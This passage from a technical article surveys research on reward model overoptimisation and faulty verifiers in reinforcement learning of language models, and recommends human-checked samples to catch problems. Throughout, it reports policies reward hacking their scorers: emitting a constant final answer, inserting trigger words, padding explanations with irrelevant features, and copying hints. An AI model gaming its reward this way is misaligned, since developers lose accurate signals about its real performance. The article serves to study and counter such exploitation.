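The labels in step 2 can't come from the reward model, because they would only repeat its mistakes. If the original scorer also accepts the confident line in the example, retraining won't help, and only the human check in step 3 can reveal the problem. DeepSeek's team used a similar loop for proofs, adding new labels for each stronger policy's work.

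*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of such a loop and compared ways of handling the old data. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human labellers, so the team could measure the "true" score at every point. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the large model picked the better answer in each pair, and the team trained a new reward model from the same starting weights.

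Training the reward model on the data from every round gave the best results. A fixed-size sample from all the rounds did worse, and the newest round alone did slightly worse than the sample. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the data had four times as much as the others, so most of its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than from the old answers in particular. All three methods were far better than a single round. When the policy moved a long way from its starting point, its true scores were negative with one round of labels but positive with four.

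Once a retrained reward model gives low scores to the confident line, the policy stops writing it, and the next batch contains no examples of it. A reward model trained only on that batch could overrate the line again, which is another reason to keep old data, though the experiment did not test this. Keeping all the data makes each round of training longer. If a team discovers a fault in its scorer, it should also relabel the old answers, or the reward model will keep learning the mistake from the old labels.

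Wolf and colleagues also compared starting points for the policy and found that restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy, it exploited the reward model badly in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even with a better reward model. Restarting discards the policy's useful learning along with the ways it has learned to exploit the reward model. In most versions the gains became small after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

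### V-STaR and Kimi K2

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) collected a verifier's training data in rounds. It kept the policy's wrong answers for the verifier, whereas earlier methods had improved a policy by training it on its own correct answers and discarded the wrong ones.

In each of three rounds, a Llama 2 or Code Llama policy wrote 16 answers to every training problem, and the team checked them against an answer key or a set of tests. They added the correct answers to the policy's training set and all the answers to the verifier's. They then trained a new policy from the original pretrained model on the policy's enlarged set and sampled again. As the policy improved, the verifier's training set gained wrong answers that were harder to recognise.

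The verifier is a language model that learns to make correct answers more probable than wrong ones. During training, its score for an answer is

r(x, y) = β log [V(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where V(y|x) is the probability that the verifier gives to answer y, ρ(y|x) is the probability under the policy after its initial fine-tuning, and β is a constant. The team put these scores into the usual pairwise loss, with every correct answer to a problem paired with every wrong one. This method, *direct preference optimization*, normally trains a policy. Here the resulting model got worse at solving problems after a few training updates, but became much better at choosing among answers.

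Sampling 16 answers in each of three rounds gave better results than sampling all 48 from the first policy, on both maths and code. On the coding problems, the verifier improved more from round to round than the policy did, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points. Using the verifier to select which correct answers to keep for the next round brought no substantial gain.

The policy in V-STaR never trained on the verifier's scores, so it could not learn the verifier's weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence for collecting labels over several rounds, but it does not show how reliable the finished verifier would be as a reward in reinforcement learning.

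That problem arose in training Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model from 2025, on tasks such as creative writing, which have no answer key. The model also acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against written criteria, and its preferences become rewards. The developers first trained the critic on a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating it with the current policy's answers to problems that a program can check.

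This gives the critic a steady supply of recent answers with labels that don't depend on its own scores. But how much this helps with creative writing depends on how well the skill transfers. A critic that gets better at detecting wrong sums may not get better at detecting when a story has become repetitive. A team using this method would still need people to check some of the answers that have no answer key.

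### When agreement supplies the reward

The policy has the most direct control over its reward when its own answers determine the labels. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). The policy wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common result and 0 otherwise. The team recomputed the most common result at every step, so the labels changed along with the policy.

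The early results were good. On two of the three training sets, the policy's peak accuracy on separate competition problems matched that of a policy trained with true answers. On all three, it was about double the original model's. Agreement is a useful signal at first because a model's correct answers tend to agree with one another, while its mistakes often differ.

On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, which is the easiest way to get a perfect reward. A policy that answers the baker's problem correctly in 20 of 32 attempts gets an average reward of 0.63, while one that answers 7 to every question gets 1.

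Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- stopping at the peak, which they could locate with true answers to 1% of the problems
- computing the most common answers once, from the original model, and keeping those labels fixed
- training only on the easiest third of the problems

The fixed labels contained mistakes too, but the policy could no longer raise its reward by changing them. Accuracy was about as good with fixed labels as with changing ones, so updating the labels had added risk for little benefit. The easiest third of the problems could also be chosen without an answer key, by taking those on which the model's answers agreed most.

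Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure in another majority-vote run. The share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. They also cite an experiment in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the team chose those problems deliberately, but not when it chose them at random.

A model's self-judgement does not have to get worse during training if most of the reward comes from a more reliable source. *StraTA* (2026) trained agents that flagged their own problematic steps, and used GPT-5.5 to check the flags. The flags' accuracy rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. The agent was rewarded mainly for completing its task, and its self-judgement carried only a small weight, so it had little to gain from judging itself generously.

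### How much random error a policy can tolerate

Gupta and Joshi report that when a policy trains on a scorer's marks, random errors shrink the learning signal by the same factor that narrows the gaps between a reward model's scores:

J = 1 − a − b

where a and b are again the scorer's false-positive and false-negative rates. In the earlier comparison on MATH-500, the answer checker had a J of 0.90 and the language model a J of 0.50. In theory, a policy learns more slowly as J falls and gets worse only if J is negative.

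Some policies learn well even with a small J. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a team reversed all the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when every reward was correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

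Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random errors in more detail. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and measured the average share of unit tests that its programs passed on 90 others. In their main experiment, they picked a share of the problems at random and reversed the test results for all of the policy's answers to them. They chose again at random each time a problem came up.

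With up to 20% of the problems reversed, the average score was within one point of the score from training without errors. It was two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and the data are consistent with a drop of nearly three points at 20%.

This form of error is unusually mild. Suppose an answer's reward is 0.4 above the average for its problem, which is the difference the policy learns from. Reversing every result for that problem turns the 0.4 into −0.4. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is

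(1 − p) × 0.4 + p × (−0.4) = (1 − 2p) × 0.4

When 20% of the scores are wrong, the training signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. Because the errors change from one scoring to the next, they average out as the policy revisits the same problem. If the scorer misjudges a problem every time, repetition doesn't correct the error.

Other kinds of error did more damage:

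| Source of the reward | Best score on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 |
| Unit tests, no errors | 0.900 |
| 10% errors, all answers to a problem reversed together | 0.891 |
| 10% errors, each answer reversed separately | 0.864 |
| 10% errors, each test result reversed separately | 0.854 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 |

The three kinds of 10% error reduce the average difference between good and bad programs equally, so J can't explain why their results differ. Reversing answers separately can put a bad program above a good one for the same problem, while reversing them together either preserves all the differences or reverses all of them. Most of these rows come from one to three training runs, so the smaller gaps are tentative.

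The judges are a more realistic test because their errors depend on the program. Both accepted over 90% of the correct programs written by the policies they trained, but the smaller judge accepted more wrong ones. The policy trained with it peaked early and then declined, even as the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Plesner and colleagues say this is consistent with the policy exploiting the judge, although one run per judge can't establish the cause. The claim in their title is fair for random errors in this setting, but the smaller judge was evidently not good enough.

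### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can't seek out a random error, but it can learn to produce an error that depends on what it writes. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments in which a checker accepted any answer with a particular feature:

| What the checker wrongly accepted | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Any answer containing the word "python" | accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker |
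| Any answer opening with "Certainly" | accuracy levelled off at 64.3% |
| Answers with a feature that fooled the checker half the time | the policy did not exploit the flaw |

How quickly such a flaw spreads depends on how often the policy already writes the feature and how much extra reward the feature brings. A flaw can therefore be almost invisible in the original labels and still spread to most of the policy's outputs. Real judges have similar flaws. In one run, the judge favoured the usual opening phrases of a solution, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

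Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed when such wrong answers take over. They assumed a scorer that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of those are wrong, then

share of answers that are correct = p(1 − q)

If the reward model's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 10% to 40%, then the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 48%. Training therefore does harm when the number of accepted wrong answers grows by more than the total number of accepted answers.

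Whether correctness improves depends heavily on the share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start. In a simple simulated task, correctness rose throughout training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. Growth in wrong answers can also be self-reinforcing, because the more of them the scorer accepts, the more they contribute to the next update.

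The team then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to a rule. The scorer checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After 20 rounds, the scorer accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues also proved that this kind of error cannot be detected from the training record, which includes the prompts, answers, rewards and everything a team can calculate from them. The record would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or many were wrong. Collecting more of the same scores or keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't help, because no method that relies on the scores alone is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing correct ones.

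Their remedy is to check some accepted answers independently and train the policy to make the wrong ones less likely. An adjustment keeps overall acceptance growing at about the same rate, so correct answers increase as accepted wrong answers decrease. The policy answered correctly 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was checked, and 95.2% when a random quarter were checked.

A quarter of the accepted answers is still far too many for people to check in a large run. If a policy writes two million answers and the scorer accepts half, people would have to check 250,000. The experiment also had only one kind of mistake, and its checks were always correct. It shows that partial checking can work, but not how little checking would be enough for a realistic task.

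### Generous and strict scorers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several faulty scorers on a task whose true score could be measured exactly. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a computer system's access rules allowed or denied a request, citing the features of the request that mattered, such as the user's role. A program could work out exactly which features were relevant.

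The policy began with a true score of 0.731. After 150 training steps, the results were:

| What the scorer rewarded | True score, one or two runs |
|---|---|
| The exact true score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| A language-model judge's assessment | 0.865 |
| The true score, with a 5% error rate for each feature | 0.821 |
| The true score, with a 15% error rate for each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Naming the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
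| Citing all the features of a valid reason, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| Citing enough features to determine the decision, with no penalty for extras | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last scorer failed because a list of almost every feature is bound to include enough of the ones that matter. By the end, the policy cited seven or eight features on average, even when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the scorer gave the policy's explanations 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

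The scorer that rewarded only the decision failed in another way. The policy almost always named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps every explanation earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing. A reward model trained on final answers could cause the same problem if the policy already gets most answers right.

For the same amount of misranking, generous scorers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. When the team repeated the experiment with different software, the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range from 1 to 10.5. The size of the damage varied even more. The damage from the scorer that rewarded padding was 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats. The evidence that generous scorers do more damage is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much more.

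A policy can often adapt to a strict scorer without becoming less accurate. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English answers. Adapting to a generous scorer usually means giving more wrong answers. They also cite an experiment with random errors and a J of 0.3, in which the policy scored 16.0 on programming problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

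Not all the evidence agrees. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more harm than false positives on grade-school maths. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and the policy did not learn to write more of those wrong programs during 800 training steps. False positives are most dangerous when the policy can produce them easily and on many problems.

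### Why the studies disagree

Error rates in these studies often measure different things. If each of ten features has a 15% error rate, only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of explanations have no errors, whereas a 15% chance of reversing a whole problem leaves 85% of problems untouched. Arunkumar's team could therefore find large losses at a rate that did little harm to Plesner's policy without the two results contradicting each other.

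Results also depend on the choice of policy. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even with random rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether this model had already seen the test problems or training brought out abilities it already had. In either case, improvement under a noisy reward does not prove that the policy learned much from the reward.

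A faulty scorer can look safe when the policy is too weak to exploit it. Arunkumar and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, more supervised training before reinforcement learning, which raised its starting score from 0.672 to 0.764. Reinforcement learning against the same scorer, which was vulnerable to padding, then lowered the model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.017 without the extra training. The models in these experiments are all far smaller than the best current ones, so a stronger policy may find flaws that these models did not exploit.

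### What a fresh human-checked sample can show

People can find what the training record hides by checking new answers in each round, preferably without seeing the reward model's scores. Suppose they check 200 accepted answers after the first round of training and another 200 after the third:

| | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted by the scorer | 60% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 90% | 65% |
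| Answers that are both accepted and correct | 54% | 52% |

The training record contains only the first row, which looks like a large improvement. The second row shows that the scorer is becoming less reliable on the policy's answers. With 200 checks, the margins of error are about four points in round 1 and seven in round 3, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The team should then look for a pattern shared by the wrong but accepted answers, such as an opening phrase, an empty answer, a repeated final result or a list of irrelevant reasons. Checking only the length of answers can miss the pattern. In the experiment on access rules, the explanations cited more features as training went on but used fewer words. Once people have found a pattern, a program can usually count how often it occurs in all the answers.

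Checking some of the same problems in every round also helps. In three majority-vote runs that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before, while single-answer accuracy stayed level or rose. An average over all problems would have hidden the loss. Checking rejected answers matters too, because a stronger policy may write correct solutions in forms that the scorer doesn't recognise.

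If the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is clearly growing, the safest response is to stop training, label the new mistakes and retrain the reward model on the old and new data. The policy should then restart from a version from before the problem began, since Wolf's experiments suggest that a better reward model may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.
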